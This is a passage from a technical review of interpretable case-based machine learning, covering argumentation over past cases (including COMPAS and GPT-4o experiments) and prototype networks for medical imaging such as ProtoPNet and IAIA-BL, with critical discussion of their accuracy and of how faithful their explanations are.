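The caution matters when two arguments attack each other. If two past applicants had identical files, but one repaid and the other defaulted, each case is an argument against the other. Neither is free of attack, so the grounded extension contains neither. Less cautious solutions would let the lender accept one of the two.

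### Defaults and exceptions

In 2016 Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni turned this model into a way of making predictions, called abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning. A case is a list of the features that are present, with one of two outcomes. The designer also chooses a default outcome, the prediction to make when nothing is known, and represents it by an imaginary case with no features. One case attacks another if it meets three conditions:

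1. The two have opposite outcomes.
2. The attacker has all the features of the case it attacks, and at least one more.
3. No other case with the attacker's outcome lies between them, with more features than the one and only some of the features of the other.

The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes irrelevant cases. If the default is in the grounded extension, the program predicts the default outcome. Otherwise it predicts the opposite.

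Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni (2025), in *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, give an example about patients' diets. The default is "unhealthy".

| Patient | Five fruits a day | Too many calories | Eight cups of water a day | Frequent high-fat food | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | | | | Healthy |
| Q | Yes | Yes | | | Unhealthy |
| R | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Healthy |
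| S | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Unhealthy |
| New patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | To be predicted |

P is an exception to the default, since a patient who ate five fruits a day had a healthy diet. Q is an exception to P, because the calories outweighed the fruit. R is an exception to Q. Nothing attacks R, so the program accepts R and rejects Q. It then accepts P, rejects the default, and predicts a healthy diet. A doctor could read this as a short debate and object to any step, for instance by denying that water makes up for excess calories.

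S has no effect on the result, although it is as close to the new patient as R is. It can't attack P because Q, which has the same outcome as S, lies between them. Gould and colleagues call such a case a spike. They fix this by letting cases with the same outcome support each other. S then supports Q, which attacks P, and the program treats this support as an attack by S on P. Nothing attacks S, so P is rejected, the default is accepted, and the prediction changes to "unhealthy".

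Gould and colleagues prefer the new prediction because they see more evidence for it in the case base. This is debatable, because two of the four real patients had healthy diets and two did not, so one side has more evidence only if the default is counted. The two patients most like the new one also differ in diet. When all the nearest relevant cases have the same outcome, the original method always predicts that outcome, provided that no two identical cases have opposite outcomes. When their outcomes differ, as here, the prediction can depend on a rule about which cases may attack which others, and a doctor is unlikely to have an opinion on that rule.

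### Preferences and learned weights

The 2016 method does not rank features by importance. Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)*, describe a program that assesses general health, with "poor health" as the default. One past patient exercised, ate well and was in good health. Another had an infection and was in poor health. A new patient exercises, eats well and has an infection. The first patient's case attacks the default. The second patient's case can't attack the first, because its features don't include exercising and eating well. The infection therefore has no effect, and the program predicts good health.

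The 2024 version lets a clinician group features and rank the groups. If infection ranks above exercise and diet, the infected patient's case can attack the healthy patient's, and the prediction becomes "poor health". The researchers tested this on patients with brain tumours, using activity data from wrist sensors and questionnaires to predict whether the disease would progress. With the activity data ranked first, the 2024 version was 78% accurate, compared with 72% for both the original method and a decision tree (a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests). It also identified 79% of the patients whose disease progressed, against 63% for the decision tree. Adding the same ranking in a simpler way reduced accuracy to 60%, so the way preferences are added matters a good deal.

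Neither version assumes that a feature always favours the same outcome. This is useful in medicine, where blood pressure can be too high or too low. The disadvantage is that the program treats an infection as bad for a patient only if past cases show that it is.

Another approach is to learn the importance of everything from data. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, give each past case a starting strength and each attack or support a weight. An argument's strength then changes according to

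new strength = max(0, starting strength + sum of (weight × strength of the other argument))

Attacks have negative weights and supports have positive ones. For example, an argument that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.2 when an argument of strength 0.6 attacks it with a weight of −0.5. The program predicts the outcome whose argument ends up strongest and adjusts the weights during training to reduce its errors.

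On data about low- and high-grade brain tumours, accuracy rose from 67% with the original method to 86%. A neural network reached 85%, but it had no hidden layers, so it was little more than logistic regression, which people can already read fairly easily. On breast cancer data the network did better, with 98% against 95%. Training is also unreliable. The model learned from only 11% of the starting points that Gould and Toni tried on the brain tumour data and 16% on the breast cancer data, and the published figures are the best they observed.

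A debate between weighted cases can also be hard to follow. The breast cancer model had 364 past cases, which allows about 66,000 pairs of cases that might attack or support each other. Gould and Toni can display all these relations, and they add a penalty during training that encourages a clearer structure, but a patient could not check the debate as they could check one between four people.

### Numbers, images and text

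The original method needs yes-or-no features, but most records contain numbers. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, train a decision tree and use its questions, such as "aged 21 or under?", as the features. On the COMPAS data, the resulting debates predicted reoffending with 66% accuracy, about one percentage point below the decision tree's accuracy, and the model was 91% smaller on average.

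Many defendants had the same answers to all the questions but different outcomes. Average accuracy across the settings tried was 49% when these contradictions were kept and 57% when they were deleted. It rose to 64% when each group of identical defendants was replaced with a single case that had the group's most common outcome. The "past case" in the debate is then a summary of a group, not a person. This is arguably an improvement for predicting reoffending, since one defendant is weak evidence about another, but it would be wrong to tell anyone that a particular person's record determined the prediction.

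De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, extend the method to images. They used computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, not medical scans. A neural network first identifies the objects and lists their size, shape, colour and material, which become the features used in the arguments. In one small example, the default puts an image in class 0. A past image with a large cylinder provides an argument for the other class, but a past image from class 0 with both a large cylinder and a large cube defeats it. Another past image would also support the other class, but the method excludes it because it contains a small sphere and the new image doesn't.

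In the training images of one class, every large cube was grey, but in the test images the cubes could be any colour. A program that had learned to rely on grey could therefore misclassify the test images. The argument-based program avoided this problem, with 76% accuracy on images like the training ones and 75% on the test images. The best competing program, which also reasons about separate objects but without arguments, fell from 99% to 82%. It was still more accurate than the argument-based program, and on a harder task with six classes it scored 91% against 63%.

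To keep the debates manageable, de Olim Gaul and colleagues grouped similar images and used the centre of each group as a case. A group's centre is an average, so a case the program cites may not be a real image.

For text, the obstacle is having to turn every past case into a list of features. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, December 2025) avoids this by requiring a list only for the new case. A language model reads each past case as ordinary text and checks whether the new case's features cover the whole situation the past case describes. If they do, the model lists which of those features are present in the past case, and the usual debate follows. If they don't, the past case stays out of the debate and its text remains private.

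The method was tested on invented credit card applications with up to ten features, such as a stable job or missed payments. The aim was to match the answer the 2016 method would give with perfectly coded cases, so the test doesn't measure whether the credit decisions were good. The method was compared with putting all the cases into a single prompt and asking for the outcome. These are the results for the language model GPT-4o when rejection was the default.

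| Features in the new application | New method | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions for the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | 54% | 64% |
| 7 | 42% | 56% | 66% |
| 8 | 74% | 46% | 52% |
| 9 | 84% | 36% | 22% |
| 10 | 98% | 18% | 28% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as cases grow richer. Another explanation for the results is that the language models tended to judge every past case relevant. When the new application has all ten possible features, every past case is relevant, so the models can't make this mistake. With six features, only about 6% of possible past cases are relevant, and the mistake ruins the debate. Real applicants rarely have every feature on the list. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, which may judge relevance better.

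### Disputing a precedent move by move

Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma's *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (2022) combines Dung's framework with Horty's theory to produce arguments that use the direction of each feature and allow more than two values. In Horty's theory, a precedent forces an outcome if the new case is at least as strong on every dimension. Their method, later named a fortiori case-based argumentation, explains a prediction after another model has made it. It needs the training data, the direction of each feature and the prediction, but no access to the model's workings.

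The explanation is a game between a proponent, who defends the prediction, and an opponent. *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2026) gives the example of officials who must decide whether an incident was terrorism. More casualties favour "terrorism", while sophisticated weapons count against it because they suggest organised crime. The new incident had three casualties and simple weapons, and the model predicts "terrorism".

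**Cite.** The proponent cites a past incident labelled as terrorism, with 15 casualties and sophisticated weapons. This should be a best precedent, meaning one with as few relevant differences as possible. For a past case c with outcome s and a new case f, the relevant differences are

D(c, f) = the dimensions d for which c(d) ⪯ₛ f(d) does not hold

The relevant differences are normally the dimensions on which the precedent is stronger than the new case. Here the only one is the number of casualties. The weapons are not a relevant difference, since simple weapons make the new incident a better example of terrorism. If there were no relevant differences, the precedent would force the outcome. A precedent is best if no other case with the same outcome has only some of its relevant differences and no others, so a new case can have several best precedents.

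**Distinguish.** The opponent replies that the new incident had fewer casualties and is therefore a weaker example of terrorism.

**Compensate.** The proponent answers that the simpler weapons make up for the smaller number of casualties.

**Counterexample.** The opponent can also cite a similar incident that was not terrorism. The rules allow this unless the relevant differences between the proponent's precedent and the current case are some, but not all, of the counterexample's.

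**Transform.** The proponent replies that, after compensation, the precedent is as good as one with no relevant differences, which would force the prediction.

A player who cannot move loses. If the proponent can answer every possible objection from the opponent, the proponent has a winning strategy and the cited precedent belongs to the grounded extension. The explanation shown to the user is this strategy, drawn as a tree with a branch for each objection.

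### A justification for every prediction

In Prakken and Ratsma's original version, the proponent may dismiss a weakness without citing anything to offset it. Suppose the new incident had one casualty and highly sophisticated weapons, and the precedent had 15 casualties and simple weapons. The new incident is weaker in both respects, but the proponent can still reply that neither difference matters, and the opponent cannot rebut this.

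This guarantees that the method can justify every prediction. It can also justify the opposite prediction for the same incident, so having a justification is no evidence that a prediction is right. If the officials took a justification as support for the model, they would be as reassured by its wrong predictions as by its correct ones.

Prakken and Ratsma defend the method by arguing that it shows the assumptions under which a decision can be justified, which also gives grounds to criticise the decision. For example, an official who sees that the label "terrorism" depends on ignoring 14 missing casualties can reject the label. Prakken and Ratsma do not present the dispute as an account of how the model reached its decision, which the method cannot determine.

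The defence works if the user reads the assumptions and knows enough to judge them, but much less well for someone who just sees a diagram in which one side wins every exchange. A fairer display would also include the strongest argument for the opposite outcome, so that the user could compare what each side has to assume. Prakken and Ratsma themselves say that the explanations need fewer features and more meaningful information, and that someone has to select from many possible explanations.

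Later versions require a reason for each compensation. In work before the 2026 experiment, Peters and colleagues added explicit preferences between sets of dimensions. Unless the system contains a preference for weapons over casualties, the proponent cannot argue that the weapons make up for the casualties. An expert can supply the preferences, or a program can derive them from a trained model.

The simpler of two automatic methods uses SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. One set of dimensions outranks another if its total importance is more than three times as large. If casualties had an importance of 0.2, weapons would outrank them at 0.7 but not at 0.5, in which case the proponent would lose the exchange. The second method first learns a set of rules, then calculates importance separately for the cases each rule covers, so weapons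 might outrank casualties in one kind of incident but not in another.

Explicit preferences give users something definite to dispute. However, a preference derived in this way comes from an opaque model, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge. It also ignores the size of a difference. If weapons outrank casualties, slightly simpler weapons can make up for one fewer casualty or a hundred fewer.

### Letting the arguments decide

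Without empty compensation, the proponent can lose, so the game itself can be used to make predictions. Peters and colleagues play it once for each outcome. If the proponent has a winning strategy for only one outcome, the program predicts that outcome. If the proponent has one for both outcomes or neither, the program predicts the more common outcome in the data.

They compared this with a decision tree and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The four data sets covered admissions to a master's programme, customers leaving a telephone company, terrorist attacks classified by whether they were suicide attacks, and reoffending in the COMPAS data. The table gives average accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The argument model is the version whose preferences depend on rules.

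| Data | Share of the more common outcome | Decision tree | Random forest | Argument model | Cases with a justification for one side only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions (500) | 92% | 89% | 92% | 92% | 86% |
| Telephone customers (7,000) | 73% | 73% | 79% | 77% | 71% |
| Terrorist attacks (7,000) | 95% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 76% |
| COMPAS (7,000) | 66% | 64% | 66% | 67% | 14% |

(In the version of the COMPAS data described in the previous section, the two outcomes were almost equally common.)

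On three of the four data sets, the argument model was about as accurate as the baseline of always guessing the more common outcome, shown in the first column of percentages. It gained more than about a percentage point only for the telephone customers. On separate data held back for a final check, its accuracy was 89% for admissions and 94% for terrorist attacks, slightly worse than that baseline.

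The Matthews correlation coefficient makes the weakness clearer. It is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth, so a model can't score well just by always giving the most common answer. For terrorist attacks in the held-out data, the argument model scored 0.11 and the decision tree 0.82.

For 86% of defendants in the COMPAS data, the program found a winning strategy for both outcomes. This fits the earlier finding that only 8% of the records were consistent, since a case base with many contradictions contains precedents for either side.

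For the remaining 14% of defendants, the arguments seemed to help. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 71% for the random forest and 66% for the decision tree. But each test included only about 157 of these defendants, and in the held-back data, which included 196, the argument model and the random forest tied at 73%. The comparison also favours the argument model, because that model determined which cases counted. A fairer comparison would let the random forest abstain too, on the 86% of defendants on whom its votes are most divided. Peters and colleagues did not test this.

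### When the program should abstain

Even if the random forest did better in that comparison, a program that reports when precedent doesn't settle a case could be valuable. It can abstain for two reasons, which a forecast of "51% likely" does not distinguish. If neither side has a justification, the past cases offer no adequate basis for a decision, and an official might look for more facts or more comparable incidents. If both sides have one, the precedents conflict, and an official might ask whether some of them are mistaken or lack an important feature.

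When the arguments don't settle a case, someone usually still has to decide it. Peters and colleagues defaulted to the more common outcome because it keeps the number of errors low, but they mention other defaults, such as the outcome with the less harmful worst case or the presumption of innocence. In criminal justice, the choice of default could matter more than the arguments, since the default determined the outcome in about six of every seven cases in the COMPAS data.

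They also suggest using a more accurate model as a backup when the arguments are indecisive, and then justifying its predictions with the original game. This would bring back the earlier problem, because some users would receive a justification that could not have failed. It would look much the same as one that could have, so the system would have to tell users which kind they were reading.

### How large the disputes become

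A justification is only useful if people can read it. The disputes in the 2026 experiment were never more than three moves deep, but some had many branches because the proponent must answer every counterexample. The average dispute had about one branch for admissions, 2.4 for the telephone customers and 72 for COMPAS. The largest had 121 branches for the telephone customers and 1,093 for COMPAS.

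Peters and colleagues consider these disputes less complex than decision trees, and so arguably easier to interpret. The decision tree for the COMPAS data had 1,993 end points and was up to 35 questions deep. But a defendant who wants to know the reason for one prediction needs only the questions that led to it, about 15 on average, which are easier to check than 72 lines of argument. The researchers also set no limit on the size of the trees. A smaller tree might have been at least as accurate, since unrestricted trees tend to fit chance patterns in the training data.

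Size is a poor substitute for asking people whether they understand. A dispute about precedents may feel natural to a lawyer or a police analyst, but to follow it fully they would need to understand the rules of the game and where the preferences came from. No study has tested whether users understand these disputes or make better decisions with them. Prakken and Ratsma called for experiments with users in 2022, and Peters and colleagues did so again in 2026.

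## Networks that compare medical images with learned examples

Arguing from past cases requires a list of features for each case, and a mammogram does not come with one. A prototype network avoids this need by comparing patches of a new image with patches of earlier ones. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, found 486 studies that used prototypes in medical imaging, more than four-fifths of them published since the start of 2024. Many use prototypes only to make training more efficient, but the studies relevant to this section also show the prototypes to the user as a built-in explanation.

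### From image patch to score

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the first popular design, and tested it on photographs of birds. An ordinary image network first turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one patch of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length that represents a typical part of one class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Each species has ten prototypes.

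For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to all 49 patch vectors and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is exact. *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* (Choukali, Amirani and colleagues, 2024) sets it to 0.0001. With that value, a squared distance of 0.01 gives log(1.01 / 0.0101) = log 100, or about 4.6. An exact match scores 9.2, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps the highest of each prototype's 49 scores, which measures how strongly the prototype's part appears anywhere in the image.

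In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bird's head scored 6.499 against the prototype head of a red-bellied woodpecker, and its wing scored 4.392 against the prototype wing. In its last step, the network multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and predicts the species with the highest total.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together. It rewards correct classification, pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the image's own class, and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that the program can show the prototype as a piece of a real photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that if this moves the prototypes only slightly, predictions that were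 correct by a clear margin stay the same. The third stage readjusts the weights between prototypes and classes, pushing those that link a prototype to other classes towards zero, so that the network rarely classifies a bird as a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker.

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with six ordinary networks on 200 bird species. ProtoPNet was more accurate than two of them and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the others.

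### What the scores reveal and what they hide

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, lists the usual reasons for considering ProtoPNet interpretable, including its simple final step, the fact that its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the idea that the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two. A user can look up every prototype, score and weight, and check the total. Whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on what the network learned, so somebody has to test it.

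The scores also don't show whether two patches match because of their shape, colour or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain the learned prototypes, so part of the built-in explanation needs a post-hoc explanation.

Every training image helped to shape the vectors, but the user sees only the few that supplied a prototype, and these may not be the most influential past cases.

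### IAIA-BL: first the margin, then the diagnosis

When Barnett and colleagues first tried ProtoPNet on mammograms, it relied on medically irrelevant regions. Its successor, IAIA-BL, classifies the margin, or edge, of a mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (spiky). The researchers left out 620 of their 1,136 masses, so the program covers fewer than half of the masses in the original data. They excluded most of these because other tissue obscured the margin, and an obscured margin is a poor guide to malignancy.

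To focus the network, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. Training penalizes the network if a prototype responds strongly outside the marked area, or anywhere in an image with a different type of margin. For images without these marks, the penalty uses a box around the mass. Barnett and colleagues also changed the scoring so that IAIA-BL averages the nine highest of 196 patch scores instead of keeping only the highest. This lets several stretches of a margin count toward the score.

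The finished network has 11 prototypes: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. The network adds up their weighted scores for each type of margin, and a logistic regression turns the three totals into a probability of cancer. A circumscribed margin lowers the probability, and a spiculated one raises it a lot. Barnett and colleagues trained this last step separately, so the cancer diagnoses could not change what the network had learned about margins.

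The first step of IAIA-BL learns from one radiologist's decisions about margins, and the second learns from laboratory findings about the tissue. When the model shows a doctor three spiculated prototypes, it is comparing the new mass with earlier masses whose margins the radiologist judged to be spiculated. Whether those earlier patients had cancer affects only the second step.

Barnett and colleagues included the margins for a practical reason. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so an unexplained "probably benign" prediction would rarely change what they do.

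IAIA-BL was originally tested on 78 images from 49 patients at Duke University, where it identified the type of margin with 83% accuracy. Its AUC for malignancy was 0.84, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen malignant image a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one 84% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.74 to 0.94, because the test used so few images.

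### The same network at other sites

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested the trained network on images from elsewhere: 103 images from 58 patients at Emory University, and 425 images from 207 patients supplied by iCAD, which sells cancer-detection software. They also tested ProtoPNet and an ordinary network, VGG-16, both trained on the Duke images.

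| Measure | Network | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of margin (AUC) | IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Malignancy (AUC) | IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 | Not informative |
| | ProtoPNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | Not informative |
| | VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.80 | Not informative |
| Activation precision | IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
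| | ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Activation precision is the share of the most strongly highlighted area that lies inside the box around the mass. VGG-16 doesn't highlight anything itself, so its figures come from a post-hoc method called GradCAM++. Only two of the 449 masses from iCAD were benign, too few for a useful AUC. (One sentence in the study gives IAIA-BL's malignancy result at Emory as 0.84, but the average fall of 0.12 that it reports for the three networks only fits 0.74.)

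All three networks got much worse at recognising margins. For indistinct margins at Emory, IAIA-BL's AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. Some of this decline may come from the labels, because one radiologist labelled all the Duke margins, several people labelled the others, and radiologists agree only moderately about margins. Differences in labelling can't explain the fall for malignancy, which biopsies had confirmed, although the confidence intervals for Duke and Emory overlap. The scanners and patients also differed between sites.

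The researchers set each network's cutoff so that it missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke. At Emory, IAIA-BL then flagged 26 of the 27 malignant images, but also 65 of the 76 benign ones. VGG-16 also flagged 26 malignant images, but only 43 benign ones. IAIA-BL found more of iCAD's 447 malignant masses than VGG-16 (398 against 312). It may simply have flagged more masses of every kind, but iCAD has only two benign masses, too few to tell.

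Moffett and colleagues conclude that interpretability can carry over to new sites even when performance doesn't, which seems too generous. Activation precision measures only the location of the network's activations, and training penalised IAIA-BL for activations in the wrong place. As the researchers acknowledge, Emory's boxes were also looser, which makes a high score easier to achieve. And if IAIA-BL classifies a circumscribed margin as indistinct and shows the doctor indistinct prototypes, the explanation is wrong even if the highlighting is exactly on the mass. Judged by whether the margin is classified correctly, its explanations became much less reliable at Emory.

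### Close for the network, different to a radiologist

In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025) asked two radiologists whether the image patches paired in prototype explanations looked alike. The researchers had trained ProtoPNet to distinguish benign from cancerous lesions in digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. Their dataset contained 200 scans from 101 patients. ProtoPNet's accuracy, averaged over benign and cancerous images, was 70%, compared with 64% for an ordinary network.

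The radiologists gave scores from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as acceptable.

| What the radiologists scored | Average, radiologist 1 | Average, radiologist 2 | Scores of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical significance of 5 benign prototypes | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3 and 4 |
| Clinical significance of 5 malignant prototypes | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2 and 0 |
| Similarity of 22 image patches to their prototypes | 3.1 | 2.6 | 14 and 10 |
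| Trust in 22 classifications, given the explanations | 2.9 | 2.2 | 13 and 7 |

The malignant prototypes did worst, although a doctor would most want a convincing explanation for a prediction of cancer. One radiologist said that aspects of the explanations were inconsistent with the signs radiologists learn to read in images, and that the computer "probably reads in a different grayscale". She may be right, but the network shows prototypes so that radiologists can check its comparisons, and they can't do that if it relies on differences they don't use.

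The low scores may also reflect a weak model. ProtoPNet missed a third of the cancerous test images, so some distrust was sensible. With only two radiologists and a test set of about 20 patients, the study is too small to show whether the low scores came from poor explanations or poor predictions.

Another way to test visible likeness is to make changes that people would barely notice and check whether the scores change. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, cite Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that ProtoPNet struggles with compressed images and images altered to mislead it. In their own tests on photographs of birds, other animals and cars, Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colour, and added noise, blur and compression.

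PIP-Net, a later design, was the most stable. Its training creates two altered versions of the same patch and rewards the network for assigning both to the same prototype. ProtoPNet, which has no such mechanism, was more sensitive to the changes when telling ten kinds of animal apart than when distinguishing similar birds or cars. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on simpler features when the task is easy. That would be a concern in medicine, where many tasks have only two classes and scanners differ between hospitals.

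### Whether the highlighted patch is the one that mattered

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the image and draws a box around the top 5%. Enlarging the grid assigns each cell to the area directly beneath it, but the cell draws on a much larger area because every layer of an image network combines neighbouring parts of the layer before. Le and colleagues warn that a displayed patch may depend on pixels outside its box.

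One can test whether the box shows what determined a prototype's score by altering the image outside the box. If the score hardly changes, the box contains what mattered, but if it changes a lot, the box misses some or all of it. Schlinge and colleagues built several measures on this idea, which they took from Sacha and colleagues.

There are two main repairs. Gautam and colleagues, in their work on chest X-rays, replaced the enlarged grid with a method that traces a prototype's score back through the layers to the pixels that contributed to it. Schlinge and colleagues used this method in their evaluation because it follows the network's computation more closely. The other repair is to build the image network so that each cell draws on only a small area of the image. This makes the box more accurate, but presumably makes the network worse at diagnoses that depend on how a lesion relates to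 the tissue around it.

The problem also affects the validation of IAIA-BL, which enlarges a grid of similarity scores in the same way. Moffett and colleagues say they know that background tissue does not explain the model's failures at other sites, because the highlighting stayed on the mass. The highlighting shows that the best-matching cells were on the mass, but their vectors may contain information from the surrounding tissue. The result therefore makes reliance on the background less likely but does not rule it out.

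### Redundant prototypes

An explanation usually shows a handful of the best matches, but the network may use far more. In Schlinge and colleagues' tests, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes responded to a single photograph with more than a tenth of the strongest score, compared with 68 of PIP-Net's 858.

In ProtoPNet, 99.3% of the weights were zero, so the total for any one species depended on only about 14 prototypes, which a patient reader could check. When the network had to recognise 49 visible attributes of animals, several of which can apply to the same photograph, only 18% of the weights were zero. Each attribute therefore depended on about 400 of the 490 prototypes, and nearly half of the nonzero weights were negative. Five good matches would explain very little of such a total. The same difficulty could arise in medicine, because a chest X-ray can show several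 diseases at once.

Prototypes of the same class also tended to have similar vectors and to respond to the same parts of an image. A doctor who sees three matching patches may therefore count them as three pieces of evidence when they all show the same feature.

### Prototypes that learn a shortcut

A prototype can also capture a feature that merely accompanies the disease in the training images. Le and colleagues mention text markers on X-rays, image edges and coloured patches on skin. A network that relies on one of these may do well at the hospital that supplied the images but fail at others.

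Chen and colleagues had noticed that some of their prototypes represented background. They proposed removing any prototype whose nearest training patches come from several different classes, since a patch of sky can appear behind any bird. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes but hardly changed how much of the highlighting fell on the background. PIP-Net, the best design on most of their other measures, had even more of its highlighting on the background than ProtoPNet. (They trained all the networks under similar conditions instead of using each design's best settings. PIP-Net normally uses a finer grid, for example, which might have helped it.)

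Choukali and colleagues found that ProtoPNet also based its predictions on irrelevant regions in microscope images of breast tumours. Detailed marks like those used for IAIA-BL would be impractical here because the images are very large and may contain many relevant regions, all of which a pathologist would have to mark.

In further tests on bird photographs, the researchers found that the problem was severe with few classes and disappeared with many, perhaps because the background is often enough to separate two classes but not 200. The finding suggested a fix that needs no marks. Their program sorts the benign images into several groups by similarity, does the same with the malignant ones, and trains the network to tell all the groups apart. The program then converts the predicted group back into "benign" or "malignant". Compared with ProtoPNet, this method improved accuracy by 8% and a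 score for the prototypes' medical relevance, based on pathologists' ratings, by 18%.

With PIP-Net, a person can look through the prototypes and switch off a suspicious one by setting its weights to zero. Nauta and colleagues did this with images of skin and bones. This is an advantage over ordinary networks, which have no list of prototypes to inspect. But it only works for shortcuts that a person can recognise. A text marker is easy to spot, but a person could overlook a prototype that shows ordinary-looking tissue, even if the network was responding to the characteristic noise of one scanner.

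Le and colleagues suggest testing repairs on images with a known shortcut. A researcher could add a marker to the training images, measure how often prototypes respond to it, and then check the network's accuracy with the marker removed. This would show how much the network relies on the marker, but not whether its explanations are faithful or help doctors.

### Five levels of evaluation

Most published studies have not tested their explanations in any of these ways. Le and colleagues closely analyzed 101 of their 486 studies, and 26 of these explain predictions by showing parts of images or whole past cases. Only four of the 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful. The rest showed a few hand-picked images, checked whether the highlighting overlapped with lesions that experts had marked, or reported scores for the prototypes themselves.

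The survey proposes evaluating explanations at five levels.

| Level | Question | Studies among the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branch to prediction | If the network also uses information other than prototypes, how much does the prediction change without the prototypes? | None named |
| 2. Region to prototype | Does the prototype's score fall without the highlighted region? | 1 (4%) |
| 3. Prototype to prediction | Does the prediction change without the prototype? | 3 (12%) |
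| 4. Prototype to clinical concept | Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful? | No total given; IAIA-BL partly |
| 5. Explanation to clinician | Do clinicians decide better with the explanations than with the predictions alone? | 1 (4%) |

The first level applies only to hybrid networks, which combine prototypes with another source of information. The prototypes in such a network could have little effect on its predictions.

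Only Gautam and colleagues worked at the second level. They replaced the pixels that their method had marked as unimportant and checked the prototype's score. At the third level, Wei and colleagues removed parts of brain scans, starting with the most important, and Djoumessi and colleagues kept only the patches of retinal scans most similar to the prototypes. Nauta and colleagues added artefacts to images and switched off prototypes. All three third-level studies then checked how the prediction changed. No study covered both levels, so none tested the whole chain from the highlighted region to the prediction.

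The third level is still useful for a network like ProtoPNet, although every prototype with a weight contributes to a total by simple arithmetic. If three prototypes detect the same feature, removing one may leave the prediction unchanged even though the feature was decisive, so a good test would also remove similar prototypes together.

IAIA-BL only partly reaches the fourth level. Overlap with the marked lesion shows that a prototype responds in the right place, but does not show that it has the right clinical meaning. IAIA-BL's results at Emory illustrate the difference.

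These percentages cover only the 26 core studies, which Le and colleagues chose mainly for new methods. They left out most studies that applied an existing design to a new disease. The tumour study by Choukali and colleagues and the tomosynthesis study by Berti and colleagues both asked specialists to rate the prototypes, but neither is among the 26. Expert ratings are therefore somewhat more common than the table suggests.

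Evidence at the fifth level is the scarcest and the most relevant to patients. In the only study at this level, by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Adding explanations to the predictions did not significantly improve their estimates further.

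## Whether similar past patients help clinicians decide

A doctor may believe that a breast lump is harmless until her software predicts cancer and shows her three earlier lumps that proved malignant. Her diagnosis may become more accurate, judged against the biopsy, and she may feel more confident in it. She may also say that she trusts the software more. But she may follow the software even when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance.

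Studies often treat these four effects as one, but one can occur without the others. A doctor who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate is worse off, because she has less reason to ask a colleague. A doctor may also follow software that she says she distrusts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, counted 11 of 57 studies in which clinicians' trust was in line with the system's competence. Three of those 11 also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

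A prediction can change a clinician's diagnosis even without similar past cases. To measure what the cases add, a study has to compare clinicians who see both with clinicians who see only the prediction. Comparing the first group with unaided clinicians would attribute the prediction's effect to the cases.

### Prototypes added to a prediction

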